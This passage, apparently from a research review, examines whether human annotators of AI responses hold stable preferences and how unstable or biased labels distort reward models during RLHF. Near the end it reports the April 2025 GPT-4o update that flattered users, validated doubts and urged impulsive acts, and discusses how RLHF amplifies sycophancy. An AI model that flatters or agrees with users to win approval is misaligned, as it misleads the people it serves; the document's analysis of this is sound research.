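| 10 | 11% | 36% |

If each comparison is asked four times, a developer would need roughly 2,300 comparisons for an 80% chance of telling 41% from 44%. If each is asked ten times, about 20 comparisons would be enough. The way the answers split also helps distinguish noise from a missing preference. If each answer is 80% accurate, 57% of comparisons will split 8–2 or 9–1 after ten askings, and only 3% will split evenly. If 64% of comparisons are coin flips, 7% will split 8–2 or 9–1, and 16% will split evenly.

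All this assumes that the answers are independent once the annotator's preference (or lack of one) is fixed. Memory breaks this assumption most easily, since an annotator who remembers an arbitrary answer and keeps repeating it will seem to have a firm preference. A bad mood that lasts a week can also affect every session in that week. Asking ten times in one afternoon therefore gives much weaker evidence than asking ten times over a month.

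### Different reasons on different days

Zaller and Feldman thought Converse and Achen were both wrong to assume that a person normally has one opinion or none (*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, 1992). In a 1980 panel, only 45–55% of people gave the same answer six months later on subjects such as relations with Russia, and about 30% would have done so by chance. Zaller and Feldman argued that most people have reasons for favouring either side of most issues and, when asked, average whichever of these "considerations" come to mind. Which ones come to mind depends partly on chance and partly on what the person has thought about recently.

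One teacher gave opposite answers about government spending in two interviews, neither by mistake. In May 1987, the teacher emphatically wanted more spending because schools were in crisis. A month later, the teacher wanted cuts because the government was too big, and did not mention schools.

Zaller and Feldman also imagine a woman who answers from the first consideration she thinks of, which is liberal 80% of the time and conservative 20% of the time. She will repeat her previous answer 68% of the time. Someone with a firm liberal opinion and a 20% error rate would produce the same pattern, so even asking each of them the question a thousand times would not distinguish them. The difference matters when a developer decides what to do with the conservative answers. On the noise view, they are mistakes that the majority answer should override, but Zaller and Feldman would call them real reactions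 to another side of the issue.

If she drew three considerations and went with the majority, she would take the liberal side 90% of the time and repeat her answer 81% of the time. People who think of more considerations should therefore change their answers less often.

To test the theory, Zaller and Feldman used interviews with 457 people in May 1987 and 360 in June, which recorded what came to mind about three policies. In one version, people explained their thoughts just after answering. Those whose remarks all favoured one side gave the same answer in both months 87–96% of the time, depending on the policy. Those whose remarks were evenly divided did so 50–59% of the time.

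This support is weaker than it looks, because each evenly divided group had only 7 to 11 people. People who have just switched sides also tend to give reasons for their new answer, so their remarks over the two months will look mixed whatever made them switch. The gap was smaller when people described their thoughts before answering. Zaller and Feldman attributed this to errors in classifying the remarks. They also found that mixed remarks within a single interview hardly predicted switching. They took this to mean that people usually don't notice their own conflict, but the result would be the same if people were justifying whatever they had just answered.

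People prompted to think more before answering did not give steadier answers, contrary to the prediction. Among the least politically aware, the two answers about government job guarantees had a correlation of 0.45 when people discussed the question first and 0.68 when they did not. The comparison was unfair, because only people who did not discuss the question could say that they had no interest in the issue. An average of 38% of the least aware in that group gave no opinion, compared with 4% of those who discussed the question first, which means many people without a view had removed themselves from the steadier group. The result still gives developers little reason to expect that asking annotators for reasons first will make their choices steadier.

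Zaller later defended the core of the model, but wrote that his book about it had understated the force of opinions that people may be unable to put into words for a survey. Annotators may have the same difficulty. A reader can consistently dislike patronising replies and still struggle to express that dislike when asked how helpful a reply is.

### What averaging many questions reveals

In *The Strength of Issues*, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) revived Achen's argument with a different method. They averaged each person's answers to many questions on a broad subject, such as the government's role in the economy. The averages were much more stable than single answers, and with enough questions they were nearly as stable as people's attachment to a political party.

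In slides titled *Multiple Measures*, Ansolabehere gives the formula behind this. If K questions all measure the same opinion with independent errors, the correlation between a person's average on two occasions is

V / (V + E/K)

where V is the variance of people's real opinions and E is the variance of the errors. A single question with a correlation of 0.40 has V = 0.4 and E = 0.6 (in units that make them add to 1). An average of ten such questions would reach 0.87.

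Averaging reduces the effect of random answers and passing considerations as well as errors from vague wording, so a steadier average does not show why answers changed. *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”* (Freeder, Lenz and Turney, 2019) makes this objection and compares different people instead. Vague wording should affect everyone, while missing opinions should be most common among people who know little about the issue. Earlier studies had compared people by general political knowledge and found mixed and often small differences. Freeder and colleagues used a narrower test of whether people could correctly place two candidates or parties relative to each other on the issue.

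In a panel from 1972 to 1976, people's average answers to four economic questions correlated at 0.88 over time among those who placed the candidates correctly on all four issues in both interviews. Among those who did so on none, the correlation was 0.36. Across six sets of four questions, the mean correlations for these two groups were 0.82 and 0.34. General political knowledge made much less difference in the 1972–76 panel, where the correlation was 0.57 in the least informed fifth of the public and 0.67 in the best informed fifth.

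They also looked at 25 economic questions from a 1992–96 panel. Going from one question to 25 raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.52 in the least informed fifth, and from 0.49 to 0.86 in the best informed. Ansolabehere's formula predicts 0.88 and 0.96, which is far too high for the least informed. Part of the shortfall may not reflect missing preferences, because someone can hold firm views on taxes and health insurance that do not line up as left or right, and averaging would cancel them out. But the correlation of 0.22 on single questions suggests that most of the least informed did not have firm views.

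Freeder and colleagues estimate that only about 20–40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. On most issues, people who knew the parties' positions but disagreed with their own party changed their answers a great deal, so many people with stable views may have been following their party. Some, though, may have chosen their party because it shared their views. An annotator who remembers the company's guidelines could also give stable answers without having a preference of her own.

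The same people also answered more consistently on issues where they knew the parties' positions than on issues where they did not. General inattention can't explain this, because it would affect all their answers. The difference also suggests that a single reliability score for each annotator is too crude, since someone may have settled views about recipes and none about monetary policy.

How much averaging helps a developer depends on what the reward model needs to learn. Averaging over many pairs can show that annotators generally prefer clearer explanations, but it can't show whether an annotator has any view on one borderline request for medical information.

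### Randomness even when people know what is better

Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, argue that neither missing preferences nor bad questions explain most changed answers. Most of their surveys closely resemble preference annotation. People choose between two political candidates, each with a list of attributes, and see the identical pair again a few questions later. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% of people changed their answer. The two questions are only moments apart, which almost rules out a real change of mind. Memory also seems to have little effect, because none of the 9,472 people in an earlier study with this design mentioned seeing a repeat.

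Jenke and King tested the older explanations. They compared four questions from a national election survey with improved versions, and none of the improvements changed the instability of answers by a statistically significant amount. They also put the same prompt before a question both times they asked it, to bring the same considerations to mind, and found almost no effect. This counts against Zaller and Feldman's theory only to the extent that the previous question determines which considerations come to mind.

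In another experiment, the researchers told people that candidate A had a 75% chance of being better for them and the country, and asked them to vote for A or B for four separate offices. Voting for A every time gives the best chance of being right on each vote, but 45% of people did not vote that way. Across eight studies of this kind, an average of 50.5% mixed their votes. One such habit is *probability matching*, or choosing an option about as often as it is likely to be right. Someone who chooses A 75% of the time, with each choice independent of the last, will change her answer on a retest 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25), even though she knows A is more likely to be the better candidate.

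These experiments are good evidence that people can have a preference and still change their answer, but weaker evidence about how often a preference is missing. Voting for B for one of four offices could be a deliberate hedge, which is different from changing an answer to a single question. Jenke and King reject missing preferences as the explanation mainly because earlier research has found systematic attitudes in the public, and their main surveys ask each question only twice. Retest agreement would be 77% if every answer had an 87% chance of being accurate, but also if 54% of answers were firm and 46% were coin flips. Jenke and King accept that lasting preferences and judgements formed on the spot would look the same in their data.

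The findings on response time are more useful to developers. People who had two seconds for each question changed their answers about half the time, as they would if they were answering at random, while those who had six seconds did so 26% of the time. Some of the random answers in a dataset may therefore come from people who would have had a view if they had read to the end.

### The same kidney decision ten times

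Boerstler and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, came closer to the test that could distinguish noise from a missing preference. They asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated the same choices in ten sessions over two weeks. Thirty people took part in the first study and 82 in the second, which used more complicated cases. In the second, answers were about 99% stable on uncontroversial cases and 86–88% stable on controversial ones.

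Given the 99% figure, carelessness is unlikely to explain most of the changes, because people who misread the screen or click at random would do so on easy cases too. Participants also changed their answers more often on cases they found difficult, and they tended to take longer over those cases, whereas careless people usually hurry.

More frequent reversals on difficult cases don't show whether a preference was missing, because both views predict them. On the noise view, people should reverse themselves more often when two patients seem almost equally deserving. Zaller and Feldman would expect the same when strong considerations favour each patient. The averages of 86–88% don't settle the question either, because they could come from everyone wavering occasionally or from a few people answering some cases at random. With ten answers from each person to each case, researchers can tell these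 possibilities apart by counting how many cases split 9–1 and how many split 5–5.

Participants might also have recognised a case after several sessions and repeated their earlier answer, which would make them look more consistent than they were. Deciding who gets a kidney matters more than choosing between two chatbot replies, so the high stability may not carry over to ordinary annotation.

### Telling a change of mind from an error

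Some answers change because the annotator's preference has changed, not because she made an error or guessed. An annotator who learns that a common painkiller can damage the liver may start to prefer replies that mention the maximum dose. Averaging her new answers with the old ones would discard what she has learnt.

Real changes of view should build up over time. If an annotator makes no errors but has a 10% chance of reversing her view each month, her agreement with her first answer will be 90% after one month, 82% after two and 63% after six. If her view never changes and her errors are independent, agreement will be the same after any interval. Zaller and Feldman report that, in panels interviewed three and five times, almost all instability in political answers appears to be random. Their own study interviewed people only twice, so it could not have shown this.

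The order of the answers also helps. Five choices of A followed by five of B match the 5–5 split expected from a fair coin, but ten flips of a fair coin produce exactly one switch less than 2% of the time. A developer who checks hundreds of sequences will still find a few like this by chance.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) applied a related idea to kidney allocation, using answers from more than 400 people over three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated cases about 6–20% of the time. The researchers also fitted a model of each person's decisions and checked whether it shifted between sessions. If a participant who first favoured younger patients has really come to favour those with children, her choices should move in that direction across many cases, including new ones. Isolated errors would barely change the weights she gives to age and children.

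The researchers found substantial shifts in several participants' models, and models trained on people's answers became less accurate over time, as would happen if people's views drifted. But a model fitted to a few dozen answers will shift somewhat even if every changed answer is an error. The shifts are evidence of a new view only if they are larger than the differences between models fitted to two random halves of the same session.

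Even a clear shift in a participant's answers may not be good evidence of what she prefers. She may have thought harder about children who lose a parent, or she may have grown bored and settled on a rule she could apply quickly. The researchers distinguish legitimate changes in moral reasoning from those caused by inattention or bias, but both can produce the same new weights, so telling them apart requires finding out what prompted the change.

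### What each pattern of answers supports

A developer can use two or three answers to each comparison to estimate how often the next answer is likely to match, but can learn very little else from them. They don't justify deleting the comparisons on which annotators changed their minds, because annotators have real preferences on those comparisons too if every answer is 80% accurate. The developer also can't assume that the majority of further answers would reveal a preference, because 64% of the comparisons may have none.

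With about ten independent answers, the pattern supports more definite conclusions.

| Ten answers from one annotator | What the developer can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all the same | Her answer is predictable enough to train on, if the question was the right one | Whether it comes from a preference, memory or a rule |
| Seven or eight one way, in no particular order | She leans that way | Whether the other answers are slips or real reasons for the other side |
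| Close to five each way, in no particular order | Her answers give no clear direction for training | Whether she has no view, is torn or is rushing |
| One way at first, then steadily the other | Her view has probably changed, so the later answers describe it better | Whether she learnt something or found a shortcut |

One even split is weak evidence that an annotator has no preference. Someone who chooses A 60% of the time will still split 5–5 in a fifth of sets of ten answers. A developer should therefore look at many comparisons of the same kind before deciding that annotators have no preference about them.

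More repetition can't resolve the unknowns in the last column, so resolving them requires a different experiment. If an annotator who splits 5–5 gets twice as long and then chooses the gentle reply nine times out of ten, she was probably rushing. If she still splits evenly, asking her only which reply is kinder can show whether she has been weighing kindness against something else.

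## How common unformed preferences are, and in which tasks

In the main studies of AI responses, the main estimates of how often judgements are unstable range from about a tenth to more than half, largely because the studies count different things. They have at most two or three answers to each comparison, often from datasets that researchers built for another purpose. Ten well-spaced answers to each comparison would give a much better estimate of how often annotators have no settled preference.

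### Two scores for one reply

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated judgements in PRISM, a dataset of 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people held with 21 language models. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes the set-up. Participants typed a message, saw up to four replies from different models, and scored each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the score as a number from 1 to 100 but did not show it to them. The model with the highest score then continued the conversation, giving two replies to score at each later turn.

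Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores that the same person gave to closely similar items, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. Of 683 pairs, 136 (20%) were inconsistent. In 71 of these, the two replies did not match word for word, so the annotator may have liked one better. The other 65 were exact repeats. The researchers examined only repeats with inconsistent scores, so it is unclear what share of all exact repeats received inconsistent scores.

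They also report that the median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores to 56% of the similar pairs he or she rated. This figure is much higher and harder to accept. In an appendix, they report nearly the same rate, 55%, in a wider pool of 43,933 pairs. But PRISM participants wrote only 27,172 messages in total, about 18 each, and few people write near-identical messages that often. Most pairs in the wider pool are probably different replies to a single message, which people are supposed to score differently.

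Ghafouri and colleagues categorised the 44 inconsistent repeats in which the same model had written both replies. By their own coding, 25 of these (57%) were non-attitudes, 14 (32%) were constructed preferences, four were measurement artefacts and one was a genuine preference. These percentages are shares of the inconsistent cases, not of all judgements. The 25 non-attitudes make up less than 4% of the original 683 pairs, but that figure is probably too low because many of the 683 were not exact repeats.

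Exact repeats were likely to be short and bland, because a model can easily write "You're welcome!" twice in the same words but will seldom repeat a whole paragraph about abortion. The 18 cases of greetings, thanks and other small talk therefore don't show that people are least consistent about such exchanges.

In the best-known case, an annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, but PRISM's design could also explain it. Participants saw up to four opening replies at once and continued the conversation with the model whose reply they scored highest. The annotator could therefore have given the reply 100 when it was the best one shown and 10 when they wanted to continue with another model.

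The score of 50 is also suspicious. Four of the nine PRISM cases that Ghafouri and colleagues print include a score of exactly 50, which is hard to hit by chance on a slider without numbers. If the slider started in the middle, some of those scores may come from people who never moved it. Those scores would be measurement artefacts, and a developer should fix the interface before drawing conclusions about people's attitudes to greetings. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that scoring on this scale is demanding and adds some noise to each person's ratings.

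### One request in two wordings

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the same 150 requests to an AI system, with no AI replies, from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). A language model had written 11 versions of each original request, from harmless to plainly harmful. Li and colleagues selected at most two versions of each, and took 64% of the final set from the three middle levels of harm because they expected people to disagree about those.

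Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests in PluriHarms. In 240 (36%) of the 673 cases where one annotator had rated both requests in a pair, the ratings differed by 15 points or more. However, similar requests in PluriHarms are probably often two versions of one original that are meant to differ in harm. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the seven pairs differed in substance. In one, the first request is for a description of children tormenting a stray cat, and the second is for an account of them injuring it over several days. By the definitions in their appendix, annotators rated the worse request more than 15 points higher in 106 cases. The count of 240 includes these cases as inconsistencies, even though the annotators had noticed a real difference.

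The three remaining pairs are a better test, because Ghafouri and colleagues judged that each made the same request in different words.

| Subject of both requests | Average ratings | Within 15 points | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6 and 6 | 89% | 5% |
| How to find security flaws in an app | 48 and 49 | 63% | 22% |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 80 and 65 | 58% | 24% |

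Most people were consistent even on the two technical subjects, but over a fifth changed their ratings by more than 30 points. The low figure for Goldman Sachs is partly due to the scale, since two ratings near zero can't be far apart.

The two technical pairs have similar rates of large changes. For the app, people's ratings moved in both directions and the averages hardly differ, so most of the changes would cancel out with more ratings. For the reactor, the first wording scored 15 points higher on average, and collecting more ratings would only measure that gap more precisely.

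The annotator who rated the two reactor requests 100 and 0 may have firmly opposed helping saboteurs both times but failed to recognise one of the requests as sabotage. The first is about ignoring alarms, while the second is about maximising power output and suppressing automatic shutdown. Someone who knows little about reactors could mistake the second for an ordinary engineering question. If the annotator did, she needed an explanation of the request, or a colleague with the right training should have judged it.

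These results don't separate the effect of wording from ordinary inconsistency, because nobody rated the same wording twice. If a fifth of people would also change their ratings by 30 points when shown an identical request again, the wording of the app requests may have had no effect. One researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and it is debatable whether the two app requests are, since one promises not to exploit the flaws and the other asks for detailed steps. A follow-up survey by Ghafouri and colleagues had only 15 participants and two pairs of requests, too few to settle the matter.

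They also measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, compared with a random batch of the same annotator's ratings. This measure varied more than four times as much between themes as between annotators, which suggests that developers should look for themes with unstable ratings before unreliable annotators. But a theme that mixes mild and severe requests will also show high variation, even if every annotator is consistent.

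### The same choice three days later

The most direct evidence comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), although the study was designed to measure whether people like it when a chatbot uses what it remembers about them. Participants compared two replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one that used their personal information and one that did not. They gave their preference on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle.

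Ten participants came back three days later and judged some of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier answers.

| First answer | Favoured the same reply again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 74% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68% |

The participants were judging answers to their own questions, so they had more reason to care than annotators judging answers to a stranger's. The researchers had also chosen pairs with large differences. Both facts should have raised retest agreement, so 68% is low for these conditions. But the questions were old, and someone who has already booked a holiday may no longer care which itinerary is better.

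The 75 comparisons came from only ten people, so they are not fully independent. Even if they were, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 77%. The gap between strong and slight preferences could also be due to chance, since a gap at least this large would appear about one time in six if there were no real difference. The researchers still treated the slight preferences as too inconsistent and tested their models only on the strong ones.

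Even the slight preferences probably contained some information, because the 59% rate is above chance. The five-point scale allowed people to say that the replies were about the same, as they did in 18% of the study's main judgements. Someone who answered at random and used that option equally often would favour the same reply again only 41% of the time.

### Explaining a choice they never made

Wu tested annotators differently, by secretly swapping their choices. In the experiment with HH-RLHF, each of the 50 participants judged 20 pairs of replies. After some comparisons, they saw a new page with the reply they had chosen and had to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the page showed the reply they had rejected instead.

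Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. One participant, comparing explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, chose a reply that traced the name to the planet Venus. The page then swapped in the other reply, which claims that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it for its accuracy.

Participants may have preferred the text they chose and still missed the swap, so this result doesn't mean that 91% of the choices had no preference behind them. To notice a swap, a participant has to remember which of two unfamiliar texts she picked, without seeing the other text or an A or B label. Similarly, a diner can much prefer one of two white wines and still not notice when the waiter pours the other. The participants had also made their choices before the swap, so missing it is weak evidence of how carefully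 they chose.

Their written explanations are more informative. Wu had language models classify each explanation by which reply it described, then checked the results by hand.

| What the explanation described | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The reply originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The rejected reply on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either | 71 | 35.5% |
| The swap itself | 18 | 9% |

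In the first row, about a third of the swaps, people defended their original choice while the wrong text was in front of them. They evidently remembered a reason for it, which suggests they had a real preference. The 42 explanations in the second row are more consistent with having no preference, since these people readily found merits in a reply they had just rejected. But they may have assumed that the page showed their choice correctly and politely described what they saw. Remarks in the third row, such as "Good response. I like it", could come from someone with no preference or someone in a hurry.

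Wu notes that people in earlier experiments noticed between a third and a half of the swaps when the answers concerned their own moral views. Stronger opinions may make a swap easier to spot, but one's own views are also easier to remember than a stranger's paragraph about Lucifer. If participants in a retest saw both replies again and nearly always made their original choice, poor memory would be the better explanation for the missed swaps. Unswapped pairs would be best for this, because swaps in an earlier experiment with photographs of faces influenced people's later choices. Wu lists a study of retest stability among the next steps.

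### What people disagree about

Much more data exists on disagreement between annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the individual judgements behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which have three to five annotators for each pair of replies. Annotators favoured different replies, and at least one of them had more than a slight preference, on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Strong preferences on both sides were less common, at 11% and 15%.

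They then read samples of these pairs to find out why people had disagreed, and could list several causes for each pair. Length was the most common cause, listed for 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Formatting, such as headings and lists, played a part in 20% and 32%, respectively. In about a fifth of the cases, the request was ambiguous. For example, a user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database. One reply described what such a server does, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. In a fifth of the MultiPref disagreements, both replies refused or objected to the request, but in different ways.

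Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' errors, but their evidence supports only part of this. They identified the causes by reading the replies, without asking the annotators, and agreed only moderately with one another about which causes applied. If two replies differ greatly in length, annotators could have disagreed about length, but the difference doesn't show whether each annotator has a settled preference about it.

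MultiPref records which annotator made each choice, so researchers could test this without collecting new data. An annotator with a settled taste for brevity should favour the shorter reply across many pairs, as long as the replies don't differ in some more important way. If she doesn't, she probably has no settled taste in length.

Mistakes in the replies contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In these cases, one annotator may have spotted an error that the others missed. The annotators could then disagree even if they all preferred correct answers, so their disagreement would not be evidence that their values differ.

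### Which tasks have been tested

People can also judge AI text very consistently. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated 300 AI responses, and the average correlation between two annotators was 0.967. Independent guesses can't agree that closely, although ratings based on a shared rule of thumb could. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. All the repeat ratings were within one point of the originals, compared with about half if the ratings had been random. But judging whether two texts are alike is easier than deciding which one is better.

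Annotators see little difference between the options in some comparisons, and they will say so if the interface lets them. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators marked 39 of 96 pairs of conversations as equally good. When they did state a preference, it matched an AI judge's correctness score in 41 of 57 cases (72%). "Equally good" can be a considered verdict, but without that option, most of those 39 answers would have been close to random.

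The evidence is uneven across tasks, and for some of them nobody in these studies answered the same question twice.

| Task | Most relevant evidence | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Quality that someone can check | Preferences matched a correctness score 72% of the time in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, while PRISM has eight inconsistent repeats of factual replies | Weak, with no rate of retest agreement |
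| Style | Zhang and colleagues often found length and formatting behind disagreements | Good on disagreement between people, but none on whether each person's taste is stable |
| Replies to one's own questions | 68% retest agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Direct, but from only ten people |
| Greetings and thanks | 18 inconsistent repeats in PRISM, all of which Ghafouri and colleagues classed as non-attitudes | Very weak, because the number of consistent repeats is unknown and the slider may be to blame |
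| Contested values | Four inconsistent repeats in PRISM, and fairly stable answers in the kidney-allocation studies | Almost none for AI responses |
| Harm in specialist fields | 22–24% of annotators moved more than 30 points between two wordings in PluriHarms | Moderate for two pairs of requests, but none for AI replies or expert annotators |

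## What unstable judgements do to the trained model

The harm done by unformed preferences depends on how people without a view choose, so a developer could not work it out from even an exact count of those preferences. If these people split evenly between two responses, their answers shrink the reward margin and make the data more expensive. But the reward model learns any habit that most of them share, such as picking whichever response looks more thorough.

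### When people without a view lean the same way

Suppose two responses are equally good, but one is longer. Annotators with a real preference make 60% of the judgements and split evenly. The other 40% of judgements are unformed, and 70% of those go to the longer response. It then wins

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 58%

of the comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a reward margin of 0.32.

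Reinforcement learning enlarges this error. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the language model moves away from its earlier behaviour, so that it doesn't chase high scores into nonsense. The penalty is a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, multiplied by a number β that sets its strength. If training finds the best balance between reward and penalty, the odds that the model writes one response rather than the other are

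new odds = old odds × exp(margin / β)

If β is 0.1 and the model was equally likely to write either response before, the new odds in favor of the longer response are exp(3.2), or about 25 to 1. The model now writes it 96% of the time, although people with a real preference were evenly divided.

The result depends heavily on β. At a β of 1, the model would write the longer response 58% of the time. Stopping training early also changes the model less. The exaggeration is not specific to unformed judgements, since a real preference of 58% would produce the same 25 to 1 ratio.

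| Unformed judgements | Share of them favouring the longer response | The longer response wins | Odds after training (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 10% | 100% | 55% | 7 to 1 |
| 40% | 70% | 58% | 25 to 1 |
| 80% | 70% | 66% | 760 to 1 |

For this pair, unformed judgements do no damage if they split evenly, even when they make up 80% of the total, but 10% are enough to distort the model if they all lean one way. A lean can also reverse a real preference. In the original example, if 55% of the people with a view preferred the brief response, the longer one would still win 55% of all judgements. The brief response would need more than 63% of the real preferences to win a majority.

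Collecting more labels only makes the developer more certain of the wrong answer. A developer with 100 judgements might sensibly ignore a result of 58 to 42, because an even split could easily produce it. With 10,000 judgements, the longer response will almost certainly win between 57% and 59% of comparisons, and chance will no longer seem a plausible explanation.

Correcting for random errors makes the problem worse. Suppose the developer knows that 40% of the judgements are unformed, assumes they are fair coin flips, and applies Chowdhury and colleagues' correction with a flip rate of 20%. Under that assumption, random errors diluted a 63% preference to the observed 58%, so the correction raises the margin to 0.55 and the odds after training to more than 200 to 1.

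*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadé and Procaccia, 2026) studies how the same process makes a model more inclined to agree with its users. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the direction of the model's drift depends on a covariance between agreement and reward. Training will make the model agree more if, among the responses it would have written before preference training, those that agree with the user score higher on average than those that don't. Judgements made by coin flip don't favour agreement, length or anything else on average, so they don't push the model in a consistent direction.

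### Leans in real preference data

The 58% in the example is invented, but leans of that size exist. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for them in seven datasets without deciding in advance what to look for. Their method has three steps:

1. They convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's list from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder re-expresses the difference as 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair.
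2. A language model reads the pairs in which a feature is strongest and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers keep only descriptions that also fit pairs it has not seen.
3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

On LMArena, a site where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, headings, lists and bold type raised a response's win rate by 19 percentage points, roughly a split of 59.5% to 40.5%, which is slightly more lopsided than the example. Refusals lowered the win rate by 31 points. HH-RLHF's annotators preferred refusals to answers that helped with violent or illegal requests, so a developer who mixes the two datasets trains on contradictory preferences.

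Movva and colleagues then reversed up to 1,000 LMArena votes, choosing the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, and trained a reward model on the result. Without the reversals, the reward model picked the right response to 8.9% of the safety questions in a standard test, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. After 1,000 reversals, it scored 46.2%, and its results on other subjects, such as mathematics, did not change measurably. Reversing 1,000 votes at random would be unlikely to have had that effect.

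These visitors probably knew what they wanted, since asking for something toxic and voting for the chatbot that supplies it expresses a fairly clear preference. Reversing the vote replaces that preference with the developer's standard. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how strongly votes that push in the same direction affect a model, but it doesn't test whether the preferences behind them were settled.

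A reward model can also generalize wrongly from a sensible preference. In Community Alignment, another of the seven datasets, annotators strongly disfavored responses that stressed environmental sustainability (−34 points), although 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model trained on these choices may give such responses lower scores even when a user asks about sustainability.

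The same dataset identifies its annotators, so it can show whether a person's taste lasts from one comparison to the next. Most annotators preferred bulleted lists, but the researchers estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. When they fitted this one taste separately for each annotator, using up to 16 of that person's conversations, they predicted the person's other choices slightly better, by at most 1.1 points on a measure of predictive accuracy. There would be no gain if annotators chose formats at random, so some disagreements about formatting do come from settled tastes.

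### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A bias in user feedback seems to have reached a very large number of people in 2025, when OpenAI released an update that the company said gave too much weight to short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

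The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model did well in OpenAI's standard behaviour tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users liked it, a decision it later called wrong.

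The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, which are much the same kind of judgement as the new reward signal. If users tend to approve of replies that agree with them, a model trained to agree will do well on both the test and the reward signal. Testing more users would have made the result look more convincing.

This is weaker evidence about unformed preferences, because nobody asked the users to rate the same reply again, and a person's liking for praise can be stable. The ratings may also have been only part of the cause, since OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of users, and described its explanation as an early assessment.

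### Random errors that accuracy hides

Random errors do less harm than systematic ones, but they still do some, and the usual measure of a reward model can miss it. Wu swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF. He trained two small reward models on each version, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, and tested them on 8,552 comparisons whose labels he had not changed.

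Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the smaller model's average reward margin, and swapping 33% halved the larger model's. Accuracy changed little at first. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. It fell by 17.4 points at 50%, where the labels contain no information and the model does no better than chance.

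Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score, not by how much, so margins can shrink a lot before accuracy changes. Changes in opposite directions also cancel out. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on clean labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Two models trained on the same clean labels from different random starting points would also disagree on some pairs, so the swaps probably did not cause all of these changes.

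The "clean" labels contain errors too. Wu infers a baseline error rate of 10–15% from the dataset's 63% agreement between researchers and annotators. That looks too low, because if disagreement is noise, 63% agreement implies that about 25% of the labels are wrong. At that rate, the margins would have halved when roughly a third of all labels were wrong in the smaller model's data and two fifths in the larger model's.

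Random label errors can also lead a reward model to score longer responses higher. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels swapped. At 50%, the scores were all close to zero, but their order still followed length, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Random labels don't favour any length, so this ordering must come from the reward model and how it trains. This is a reason not to treat random labels as entirely harmless, even though the resulting scores are small.

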